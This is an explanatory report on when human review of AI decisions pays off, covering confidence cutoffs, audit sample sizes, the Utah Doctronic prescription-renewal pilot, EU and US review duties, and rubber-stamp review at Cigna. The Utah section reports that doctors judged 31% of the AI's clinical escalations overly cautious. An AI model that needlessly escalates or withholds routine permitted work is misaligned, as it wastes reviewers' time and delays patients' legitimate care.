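Many organisations have a review team of a certain size and want to use it well, without setting a price on each check. Muric and Minton consider an AI that gives each case a probability, p, that the answer is yes. The organisation sets two cutoffs for p. Software answers no below the lower one and yes above the upper one, and people review everything in between.

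Suppose a case has two possible answers, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and the software picks the likelier one. Its chance of being wrong is the smaller of the two probabilities. Review can improve expected accuracy on that case by at most this amount, which is 50 percentage points when p is 50% but only 10 when p is 10% or 90%. Reviewing the cases closest to 50% first therefore gives the most right answers from a fixed number of reviews.

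The best range of cases to review shifts when one kind of error costs more than the other. Suppose wrongly refusing a valid claim costs €800 and wrongly paying an invalid one costs €200. Review is then most useful for a claim with a 20% chance of being valid, because paying it and refusing it both have an expected cost of €160. Review is less useful for a claim with a 50% chance, because the insurer can pay it without review at an expected cost of €100.

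Muric and Minton find a similar shift when they score the system by F1, a common measure that combines the share of true matches found with the share of reported matches that are right. They simulated batches of 10,000 cases and tried 900 pairs of cutoffs. When the AI's probabilities clustered evenly around high and low values, the best F1 with 20% of cases reviewed was about 0.93 out of 1. Reviewing more cases raised the score by smaller and smaller amounts.

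They also applied the method to software at their own company, InferLink, that decides whether two records refer to the same thing. The software was very confident about most pairs. They estimated that reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs was enough for an F1 above 0.985, and that reviewing just under 5% brought it close to 0.99. They didn't have the correct answers for these pairs, so they calculated the scores by assuming the software's probabilities were accurate. If the software is confidently wrong about some pairs, the estimate doesn't include those errors.

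The calculation also assumes that reviewers are always right. With the claims reviewers' error rates, checking would add errors wherever the AI's chance of being wrong is below 2.1%, so those cases are better left unchecked even when staff have time to spare. Cases where the AI's chance of being wrong is near 50% can be hard for people too. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, people judged only 62% of such statements correctly, so review gained 12 percentage points rather than the 50 that a perfect reviewer would have gained.

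### Automating the confident cases

Agarwal and colleagues chose their cutoffs by measuring how accurate people were instead of assuming they were always right. People in their experiment were more accurate than the AI only when its estimated probability that a statement was true was between 33% and 69%, so the AI could classify the rest without human review.

The researchers then tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged 40 statements. The table also shows results for the AI alone, for comparison. The times are averages over all statements, including those no person saw.

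| Arrangement | Right answers | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 |
| People judge everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 |
| People judge everything and see a three-level signal | 72.5% | 45 |
| AI decides confident cases; people judge the rest alone | 74.7% | 16 |
| AI decides confident cases; people judge the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 |

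When people judged every statement with the AI's help, they took 45 seconds per statement and were less accurate than the AI alone. Letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and cut the time by more than half. Nearly all the benefit came from this division of work. Showing people the AI's probability for the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

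Compared with the AI alone, the best arrangement avoided 1.6 errors per hundred statements, or one for every 21 minutes of human time. People avoided roughly one error every 6 minutes when the AI's probability was 50%, but almost none near the cutoffs of 33% and 69%, because Agarwal and colleagues set those cutoffs to maximise accuracy without counting staff time. A fact-checking organisation that pays its staff should send them a narrower range of probabilities to review.

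The range matters more as AI improves. The researchers estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right on 86.4% of the statements on its own with web search. For the highest accuracy, people would still judge 13.9% of statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, the model in the experiment. But most of those statements would lie near the edge of the range, and people would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. If each statement still took about 44 seconds, people would avoid one error for every 25 minutes of work, not much worse than before. Having people judge every statement would lower accuracy to 83.0%. So selective review can still be worthwhile when reviewing everything would do harm, though fewer statements need review as AI improves.

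Even the 0.4 points may be too high. The researchers looked closely at 20 statements that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently got wrong, and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them.

### When the AI's confidence is uninformative

Selective review works only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Suppose the insurer checks 300 of its 1,000 claims but cannot tell which are risky. It avoids 6 errors on average instead of 24, and its net gain falls from about €3,870 to €300. It would do better to check every claim and gain €1,000. For this insurer, a good confidence score is worth up to €2.87 a claim, even if it doesn't make the AI more accurate.

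Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much checking different set-ups require. Ahuja, also an independent researcher, ran four AI models on six kinds of financial document work:

- extracting terms from fund documents
- screening names against a list
- reconciling account balances
- classifying clients under EU rules
- summarising long filings
- comparing several filings

In the plain set-up, the AI only did the task. In another, it also had to cite a passage for each answer and state its confidence. A third added a second pass in which the AI checked its own work.

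Ahuja then asked what share of the answers a person would have to check, starting with the least confident, to leave errors in no more than 1% of all answers. With the plain set-up, the person would have to check every answer, because there was nothing to sort by. With citations and stated confidence, the share fell to 49%. Accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 96.2% for the plain set-up, so the share fell because reviewers had some idea which answers were likely to be wrong, not because there were fewer errors.

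The 49% figure is realistic in that Ahuja set the confidence cutoff on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Choosing the cutoff with hindsight would have given 40%, which no real office could achieve. Even so, the remaining errors exceeded 1% in 3 of 20 combinations of task and model, so an organisation relying on such a cutoff would sometimes miss its target.

The 100% figure for the plain set-up is less convincing. At its average error rate of 3.8%, reviewers who corrected every error they checked could have reached the 1% target by checking a random 74% of answers. In the task of extracting fund terms, every model was right every time, so an insurer or bank could have used a sample audit to justify much less checking. Stated confidence still helps, but part of the fall from 100% to 49% comes from assuming that everything must be checked when there is no confidence score.

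Stated confidence was also a weak guide to which answers were right. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence only about 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. For summaries of real filings, the figure across set-ups was 52%, so a bank that sorted those summaries by confidence to decide which to review would be choosing almost at random.

The self-checking pass reduced the share of answers needing review from 49% to 44%, but missed the error target in 4 of 20 combinations instead of 3. It took 22 seconds per run, compared with 12 for citations and confidence alone. Ahuja does not consider the pass worthwhile, but it could be if machine time is cheap and human checks are slow. At three minutes a check, reducing the share reviewed by 5 percentage points saves an average of about 9 seconds of staff time per answer.

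### Choosing what to check within a case

Reviewers can also save time by checking only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tried this on about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity, and had an AI assess all of them. A selection rule then chose which aspects a human should assess. Human assessment was most useful for the aspects that mattered most to the final score and that the AI's assessments predicted worst.

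Tan and colleagues predicted papers' final scores about as well with 20–30% of the human assessments as with all of them. Simple rules for choosing the assessments also worked well, including ones that chose the same aspects for every paper. Review time would probably fall by less than the number of assessments, because a reviewer who judges only a paper's soundness still has to read most of it. The scores being predicted also came from human reviewers, so a good prediction reproduces their mistakes.

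*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) applies a similar idea to SNAP, the programme that helps low-income Americans buy food. From October 2027, states that pay out 6% or more of the money in wrong amounts must fund part of the benefits themselves, which could cost some of them over a billion dollars a year. Experienced staff can reduce errors by checking applications before payment, but states don't have enough staff to check every application.

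The study, published in November 2026, simulates three ways of directing those checks, using government records of errors that auditors found in real cases:

- **Risk scores.** A statistical model ranks cases by their chance of error. Reviewers start at the top and search chosen parts of each case, such as earned income. Each part takes 10 minutes, and a search has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there.
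- **AI flags.** A language model reads the file and points to specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes. Four in five flags are real errors, and reviewers correct 80% of those.
- **Both together.** Reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

Of the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C., 27 started at or above the 6% limit. Choosing cases by risk score brought 25 of the 27 below the limit, choosing them by AI flag brought 19 below it, and combining the two methods brought 26 below it. Where both risk scores alone and the combination succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much review time.

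Reviewing only the cases the AI flagged was not enough in some states, because a language model can't detect errors when the evidence is missing from the file. If an applicant never mentioned a job, there is no payslip to compare. In California, reviewing only flagged cases brought errors below the limit with about a tenth of the staff time that risk scores needed. In Massachusetts, fixing all the errors the AI could detect did not bring errors below the limit, so reviewers had to search unflagged cases too.

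No one has yet shown that an AI can flag SNAP errors this reliably, and much of the sevenfold difference comes from the assumptions. An hour of checking flags covers 12 of them and corrects 7.7 errors on average. An hour of ordinary searching covers six parts of cases and succeeds in at most three, even if every part contains an error. Checking flags would therefore correct far more errors per hour than searching, even with a perfect ranking of cases. When Chohlas-Wood assumed that the risk model could perfectly identify which cases contained errors, using it still cost three times as much as the combination, because reviewers had to find the errors themselves.

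The ratio depends on how long each check takes:

| Minutes per AI flag | Minutes per ordinary search | Cost of risk scores alone relative to the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 10 | about 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 14.0 |

Doubling the time per flag reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it. The time for an ordinary search matters more, and the simulation's 10 minutes for each part of a case may be too long. In one state that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in less than 5 minutes, which the simulation would count as 20.

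## Measuring the net gain in a working service

The SNAP simulation relied on assumptions about how long a check takes and how often it corrects an error. A service that already employs reviewers can measure both, along with the errors that reviewers introduce. The best way is to assign cases at random to the AI alone, to staff alone, or to staff who review the AI's output, wherever each is safe and lawful. Auditors then work out the right answer for a sample of cases without knowing how the service decided them.

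### Assigning and recording cases

For each claim, the insurer should record the AI's output, the reviewer's first view, the final decision and the minutes spent. This is harder than measuring an AI's accuracy because, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, it means recording the interaction, including any revisions. The first view lets the insurer tell a reviewer who made a mistake by following the AI from one who would have made the same mistake anyway. But writing it down changes the review and may lengthen it. The insurer should therefore ask for a first view on only a random subset of reviewed claims, and measure review times and error rates on the rest.

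Comparing separate groups takes a lot of auditing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 6% to 4%, the insurer needs about 1,860 claims in each group. At ten minutes a claim, auditing both groups takes about 620 hours.

The insurer can avoid most of this work by comparing the AI's decision with the reviewer's on the same claims. The AI's output, saved before review, is what the AI would have decided alone. The two decisions differ only where a reviewer changed something, so auditors need to determine the correct answer only for those claims. Reviewers would change about 31 of about 780 claims, and auditing those 31 would take about five hours and give the insurer the same chance of detecting the gain. Auditors should also get some unchanged claims. Otherwise they'll know that every claim they see is disputed, and the insurer won't learn how many errors its reviewers miss.

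A study of this size can show that review reduces errors, but not that it saves more than it costs. If an error costs €200, a three-minute check has to avoid more than 1.5 errors per hundred claims to cover its cost. In the claims office it avoids 2, a margin of 0.5. Detecting that margin instead of the full reduction of 2 takes 16 times as many claims, or about 12,400, with about 500 changed claims to audit. Dropping the check by mistake would cost only €1 a claim, so an insurer with few claims could reasonably settle for the smaller study.

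The insurer still needs separate claims to find out how staff perform alone. It also needs a different design to measure delay. If all three groups share the same staff, the claims the AI decides alone shorten the queue for the others, so comparing their waits would be misleading. The insurer can instead assign whole weeks to each arrangement, as the eye clinic in Bangladesh did with days. Weeks are safer than days when a backlog can carry over to the next morning.

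A small review team also provides less evidence than the number of claims suggests, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Lijo simulated a study with 16 workers doing 15 tasks each. When the analysis treated all the tasks as independent, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time. Recalculating the result with each worker left out in turn raised this to 95%.

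### When the AI cannot decide alone

Some organisations, such as private Medicare plans when they refuse treatment on medical grounds, can't let the AI act alone even for a trial. They can still run the AI silently, storing its answer to each request while professionals decide without seeing it. Auditors then compare both answers with the correct one.

Testing on past cases gives results sooner, but an AI may have seen those cases in training. In the experiment on financial briefs, Lijo used company accounts filed after the developers collected the models' training data. An insurer could similarly use claims that arrived after its AI's training data was collected.

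It is harder to establish whether the AI was right when nobody acted on its answer. Suppose an AI running silently would have recalled a woman for further tests, but two radiologists cleared her. Without those tests, researchers may have to wait years to learn whether she had cancer. If they count her as healthy in the meantime, they may record a false alarm when the AI had found a cancer.

Silent running also can't measure how much shorter the queue would be without review, or how claimants would behave if they knew that no person had read their file, so an organisation that gets good results from a silent run still needs to withdraw review gradually.

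### Mistakes that distort the result

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed 16 experienced software developers on 246 tasks and found that they took 19% longer when they could use AI. According to Lijo, the developers' estimates of the effect were off by about 40 percentage points. AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, but there is little reason to think that people have become better at timing themselves. The insurer should use its software's time logs to measure review time, and check them for breaks.

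Averaging ratios can reverse a result. Suppose a simple claim takes 5 minutes by hand and 10 with AI, and a complicated one takes 60 by hand and 30 with AI. The time ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so AI appears to make staff 25% slower, yet the total time falls from 65 minutes to 40. A manager paying for hours should divide total time with AI by total time by hand, and total errors avoided by total hours of review. The two methods can also agree on the direction of an effect but differ on its size. Lijo calculates from METR's data a slowdown of 19% on a typical task but 24% in total hours.

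An insurer may also search its results for types of claim on which the AI needs no review. If it picks the types with the best results and then quotes those same results, it will overstate the AI's accuracy. Lijo gives an example in which an AI succeeds 80% of the time on every type of task. Researchers test each type ten times and call it reliable if the AI succeeds at least nine times. By luck, about 38% of the types pass, with an apparent success rate of 93%. The insurer can avoid this error by choosing the types from half of its claims and measuring accuracy on the other half.

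Choosing a confidence cutoff with hindsight causes the same problem. Ahuja reports that this choice understated the amount of checking by a factor of about 2.7 when the AI stated no confidence, and by much less when it did.

Planting errors takes little effort and lets a service measure catch rates, but some planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. In Lijo's experiment, AI reviewers caught 89% of the wrong figures that came from another company's accounts, perhaps because the same number then appeared twice in the brief, but only 44–67% of the other kinds of error. If the insurer planted only easy errors and measured a catch rate of 89% when the real rate was 50%, it would believe that review avoided 4.3 errors per hundred claims instead of 2. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's real past mistakes, which makes such an overestimate less likely.

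Auditors miss errors too. If they miss the same share in every group, the measured gain is smaller than the real one but has the same sign. In the claims office, auditors who missed a quarter of all errors would measure error rates of 4.5% for the AI and 3% for the reviewed claims. Review would then seem to avoid 0.3 errors an hour instead of 0.4, and 0.3 is the break-even rate if each error costs €200. Auditors who miss more errors in one group than in another can make the groups seem to differ when they don't, so auditors shouldn't know who or what made each decision.

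A wrong answer key can also pass many checks. In one of Ahuja's tests, AI models had to classify a client under EU rules. The client fell just short of every size limit, but the key put it above them. Two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. All of Ahuja's automated checks passed, and the mistake was found only because the result looked implausible. An insurer should therefore have a second auditor look at cases where the first auditor's answer is surprising.

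### How many clean audits justify ending review

An organisation may want to stop reviewing once the AI's error rate is low enough that checking costs more than it saves. If the AI errs in a share q of cases, the chance that k independent audits find no errors is (1 − q)^k. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than q, the organisation needs enough clean audits to bring that chance down to 5%:

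k = ln 20 ÷ −ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 ÷ q

If an organisation audits n cases and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In Lijo's example of checking time, a check stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below 0.85%, so the organisation needs 352 audited cases with no errors to justify dropping the check.

| Tolerable error rate | Clean audits needed | Hours at 10 minutes each |
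|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 |
| 2% | 149 | 25 |
| 1% | 299 | 50 |
| 0.85% | 352 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 |

Many good AI systems would fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, well below the 0.85% limit, has only a 17% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. The organisation can allow one error if it audits about 560 cases instead, but it has to decide this before it starts. If it restarts the count after each error, even an AI that errs too often will eventually pass.

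The calculation also assumes that auditors find every error. If they find only three in four, the organisation needs about 470 clean audits instead of 352.

An audit that finds no errors is much weaker evidence of a low error rate when the cases are related. The AI that drafted Lijo's financial briefs made no errors in 140 of them, which would put its error rate below 2.1% if the briefs were independent. But they came from only 20 sets of company accounts. If the AI tends to get all the briefs from one set right or all of them wrong, the evidence is closer to 20 independent briefs without errors, and the error rate could be as high as 14%. An insurer that audits 352 claims from the same few repair garages has a similar problem.

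The result also applies only to the mix of cases in the sample. If 2% of the insurer's claims concern electric cars, a random sample of 352 will include about seven of them. Seven clean audits are compatible with an error rate of up to 35% on such claims. The AI could pass the test and still be bad at these claims, which would matter if they became common. The insurer should keep reviewing types of claim that it has barely tested, and keep auditing a sample of the rest.

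### What to report and when to repeat the test

Ferrario and colleagues propose a checklist for reporting how well people and an AI work together. The table covers the checklist's items on gain, cost, threshold and review date, using the claims office as an example. The cost is €3.80 per claim, including corrections, second opinions, records and audits.

| Item | What to report | Claims office |
|---|---|---|
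| Performance | Loss for people alone, the AI alone and both together | 8%, 6% and 4% of claims |
| Gross gain | Its size and how stable it is over time | 2 errors per hundred claims |
| Interaction cost | The unit, what it includes and how the organisation estimated it | 3.8 staff minutes a claim, from time logs; excludes fixed costs and delay |
| Efficiency | Gross gain divided by cost | 0.32 errors avoided per hour |
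| Threshold (λ) | Its value and how the organisation chose it | 0.30 errors per hour, from €60 an hour and €200 an error |
| Net gain | Whether it is positive | Yes, about €0.20 a claim |
| Review date | How often the organisation will reconsider λ | Every six months |

The entries on gain omit a margin of error, which Lijo's own checklist includes and which would change how a manager reads this table. After a study of 780 claims, the 95% interval for the gross gain would run from about 0.6 to 3.4 errors per hundred claims, or 0.1 to 0.5 errors avoided per hour. The threshold of 0.30 is near the middle of that range, so the insurer wouldn't know whether its review is worthwhile. The report should also include how long staff take without the AI, which the net-gain formula leaves out.

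A model update is the clearest reason to repeat the test before the review date. The insurer can first run the new model on claims that auditors have already decided, which takes almost no staff time but measures only the AI's error rate. Reviewers may trust the new model more or no longer recognise its mistakes, so the insurer also has to measure their catch rate and false override rate again on live claims.

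A change in the mix of cases has a similar effect. After a storm, for example, an insurer may receive many claims for a kind of damage that was rare in the test. The insurer should compare the mix of incoming claims with the mix in the test, because it can see a change in the mix immediately but may not discover the errors for months.

Staffing changes can alter both the gain and the threshold. New reviewers may catch fewer errors, and losing two experienced reviewers may lengthen the queue and make each remaining hour of review more valuable. Depending on what changed, the insurer may need to remeasure accuracy or only recalculate λ.

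Once an organisation ends review, it stops collecting evidence on what reviewers would add. It can avoid this by continuing to send them a small random share of cases.

### Withdrawing review in stages: prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is running a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, with doctors checking less as the evidence builds up. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the title. The AI may renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not prescribe anything new or handle controlled substances. Review has three phases:

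- **Phase 1.** For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase 2.** For the next 1,000 patients, the AI's renewals go straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- **Phase 3.** Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Press accounts differ from these terms. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, which would be a stricter test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Phase 2 as a review of a 10% sample.

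The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for them. In April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce refused a call from most members of the state's medical licensing board to suspend the pilot, because doctors were still approving every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The department added that the AI must show "consistent safety" before Phase 2 begins. Without a numerical threshold, the state and the company could easily disagree about whether the AI has met that requirement.

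In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In total, 97% of the recommended renewals were approved by at least one doctor.

The 97% is weaker evidence than it looks. No second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved, some of which might have failed too, so a second opinion could only raise the figure. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, judging the AI's work from information that the AI had gathered. A blind audit would give each doctor the patient's records without the AI's recommendation. The state has started an independent review, which may resolve some of these problems.

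The first batch is also small for its purpose. Even if doctors had agreed with every renewal for 250 unrelated patients, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. With 192 drugs on the list, the batch averages 1.3 patients per drug, so the AI could reach Phase 2 with many drugs barely tested or untested. According to Doctronic, many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Those renewals add less evidence than renewals for new patients would.

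Phase 3 would be slow to reveal a decline. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 of them are wrong. A 5% sample would miss all 10 in about 60% of months, and a 10% sample in about 35%. That may be acceptable for antihistamines but not for blood thinners, and both are on the list. Sampling the riskier drugs more heavily would find serious errors sooner with the same number of doctors' hours.

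The AI sent the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors judged 31% of its clinical escalations overly cautious. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. This would save doctors' time, but the earlier agreement figures don't cover the requests that the AI would approve instead of escalating. The state should therefore treat such a change as a model update and have doctors review those kinds of request first.

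The pilot under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* can't yet show whether withdrawing review produces a net gain. After about three months, the agreement reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits, because most measures of benefit belong to later phases. Its measures also don't include how long doctors spend on each review or how often they err without the AI.

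The pilot was still in Phase 1 after seven months, around August 2026, so doctors were approving every renewal. One of Doctronic's founders had said that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. The agreement's initial 12 months ran until October 2026, and it could be extended once by up to a year. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October. Utah had by then added three more, including one for first-time acne prescriptions (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

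## Reasons to keep or require review that the calculation leaves out

Doctors in the Utah pilot approve every prescription renewal because the state's agreement requires it, whether or not this prevents enough errors to justify their time. Laws impose similar duties on many other services. An organisation may also want review for benefits that a count of errors doesn't measure, such as giving people someone to appeal to.

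### Where the law requires a person

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, policing and access to public services. Developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much (European Commission, *Article 14*). Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

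Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act don't allow an organisation to drop oversight of a high-risk system because reviewers cost more than the errors they prevent. Cost can still affect how the organisation arranges that oversight, because oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks" and Article 26 leaves organisations free to decide how to use their own staff. Neither article requires a person to approve every output, so selective review backed by audits could be enough for many systems.

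The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. However accurate the AI is, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act's recital on oversight, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, attributes this to the serious consequences of a wrong match. It also says that the rule should not create unnecessary burden and that the person operating the system can be one of the two. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate, so the burden of checking can still count in uses where a wrong match could lead to an arrest.

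These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The duties would probably not apply to the claims office's AI, because the only insurance uses on the list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

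Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, for example where the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly agreed to it.

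An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human check. The Spanish privacy regulator, AEPD, says in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that a reviewer needs the authority to change the result, the skill to judge it, freedom from pressure and enough time for each case. A person reviewing 100 reports of 100 pages every day would have to read 21 pages a minute, which the regulator considers unworkable. Having one company produce a score and another act on it may not avoid Article 22 either. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the score plays a decisive part in another company's decision.

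Article 22 does allow a cheaper option than checking every claim. Where an exception applies, claimants still have the right to human intervention, to give their side and to contest the decision. The ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, notes that this intervention is needed only case by case. If 3% of claimants asked for a 15-minute review, the insurer would pay an average of 45 cents a claim, compared with €3 for a three-minute check of every claim.

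The ban may loosen, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to make automated decisions easier. However, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft by the member states appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The member states agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament should settle its position in February and then negotiate with the member states.

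California has a narrower rule for health insurance. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the patient's own history and the treating provider's recommendation. Insurers can generally still let software approve requests, but the law has no exemption for reviews that cost more than they save.

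### What a duty does to the calculation

An insurer compares the full cost of every arrangement, including using the AI alone, unless a legal duty to review limits it to the arrangements the law allows. Suppose the claims office's AI is wrong on 3% of claims. Using the AI alone costs €6 a claim in errors, while the three-minute check costs €8.06 in errors and staff time. If the law requires a person to check every claim and no cheaper check is lawful, the duty costs the insurer €2.06 a claim. The insurer can't save that money by dropping review, but it can look for a better form of review.

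An insurer with a duty to review only refusals can spend longer on each one at a lower total cost. If the AI proposes to refuse 100 of every 1,000 claims, reviewing each refusal for ten minutes costs €1 per claim received, a third of the cost of reviewing every claim for three minutes.

But if the law required only a person's approval, the cheapest way to comply would be to have a reviewer click to approve, which takes two seconds and costs about 3 cents. A legal duty to review therefore needs a standard for what the review achieves. The EDPS (2025) calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The insurer could apply that definition by setting a minimum catch rate and a maximum false override rate, measuring both with planted cases, and choosing the cheapest review that meets them.

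### Review in name only

Ben Green doubts that people can meet such a standard in most cases. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), his study of 41 policies that call for human oversight, argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies can then do harm, because an agency that would struggle to defend a flawed algorithm can say that a person checks every result, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Wilson and colleagues quote Green's description of this as a "loophole" for adopting flawed algorithms.

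The best-known example of nominal review comes from Cigna, a US health insurer. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna used software called PxDx to find claims where the diagnosis did not match its list of accepted tests and treatments. Company doctors then signed the refusals. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 15,000 hours if they had spent three minutes on each claim.

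Cigna disputed the report. It said that PxDx was simple code-matching, not AI, that it sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests, and that, because the review came after treatment, nobody was denied care. The last point is fair, but a patient can still end up with the bill. The first is a reasonable defence of automating the decision, since a doctor adds little to matching two codes, but it is a weak reason to have a doctor sign the result. The signature suggests a medical judgement that nobody could make in 1.2 seconds.

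Cigna's doctors may not be unusual. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee about "quasi-automation", in which someone looks at an automated decision for three to five seconds so that the organisation can say a human decided (transcript on openparliament.ca).

Defenders of legal review duties can reply that cases like these break the rules. European regulators treat a decision as automated if the reviewer has no real influence on it, so a token check brings no legal benefit. This is right in principle, but a regulator that sees only a signature can't tell how the reviewer reached the decision. Regulators could do little to enforce the rule unless organisations recorded review times and tested how often reviewers catch errors.

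The evidence on people's abilities is also less bleak than Green suggests. The doctors who checked AI-extracted facts against hospital records seem to have removed most of the AI's errors. Oversight also includes more than spotting wrong answers. Gaube and colleagues count taking over when an AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence, which can prevent harm even if the reviewer never improves on a working AI.

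The design of the review job matters too. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI's conversations with statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to look at made the work more stimulating, but they still doubted that their feedback had an effect, probably because the lecturer used it to update the AI only once. The study didn't measure how many errors the tutors found, but telling reviewers what happened to their corrections takes little effort and is worth trying anyway.

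Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both claims to public review. This is a better rule than requiring human review of every decision, because an agency couldn't use its reviewers to justify a bad system without evidence that they catch errors.

### Someone to answer for the decision

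People who lose a benefit or a claim may want a person to explain the decision and listen to their objection, even if the AI was right. The insurer can put a monetary value on the errors that an appeal corrects, but it would struggle to do the same for the chance to be heard. It could instead handle this outside the calculation, for example by guaranteeing that anyone it refuses can, within five working days, reach someone with the power to reverse the decision.

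An appeal usually provides this more cheaply than reviewing every case, and the person hearing it has information that the AI never had. But many people don't appeal. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only 5% of patients to contest a PxDx refusal. An insurer that relies on appeals should therefore also audit refusals that nobody contests. Appeals also don't help when the harm comes before an appeal can be heard. The Spanish regulator gives the example of a passenger about to board a flight, who needs a person to step in before the decision takes effect.

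Naming a reviewer on each file doesn't necessarily make anyone accountable. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. A claims reviewer with three minutes per file can't fix a faulty model or hire more staff. The manager who chose the AI and set the review time can do both, so that manager should answer for the overall error rate.

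### Small groups hidden in the average

The average error rate can be acceptable even when the rate for a small group is high. Suppose 200 of an insurer's 10,000 claims include documents in a foreign language. The AI gets 20% of those claims wrong and 5.7% of the rest, so its overall error rate is 6%. As with the electric-car claims, a random audit would include too few of these to reveal the problem. Auditing 100 of the foreign-language claims would take 17 hours and measure their error rate to within about 8 percentage points.

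Checking individual cases is a poor way to find unfairness, because a reviewer who sees one refusal can't tell that similar people are refused more often. Gaube and colleagues assign this job to monitoring across many decisions. Once the insurer has found the group, the usual comparison of costs and benefits may be enough to protect it. With the reviewers described earlier, a check is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 5%, so the insurer should check all 200 claims even without counting unfairness.

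A group's error rate can also be higher than everyone else's but still below that cutoff. If the AI errs in 4% of the group's claims and 1% of everyone else's, reviewing the group's claims cuts its rate to about 3% but costs about €1 more per claim than it saves, or about €200 for 200 claims. An insurer that considers the gap unfair can decide whether to spend that money on review or on improving the AI's reading of foreign documents.

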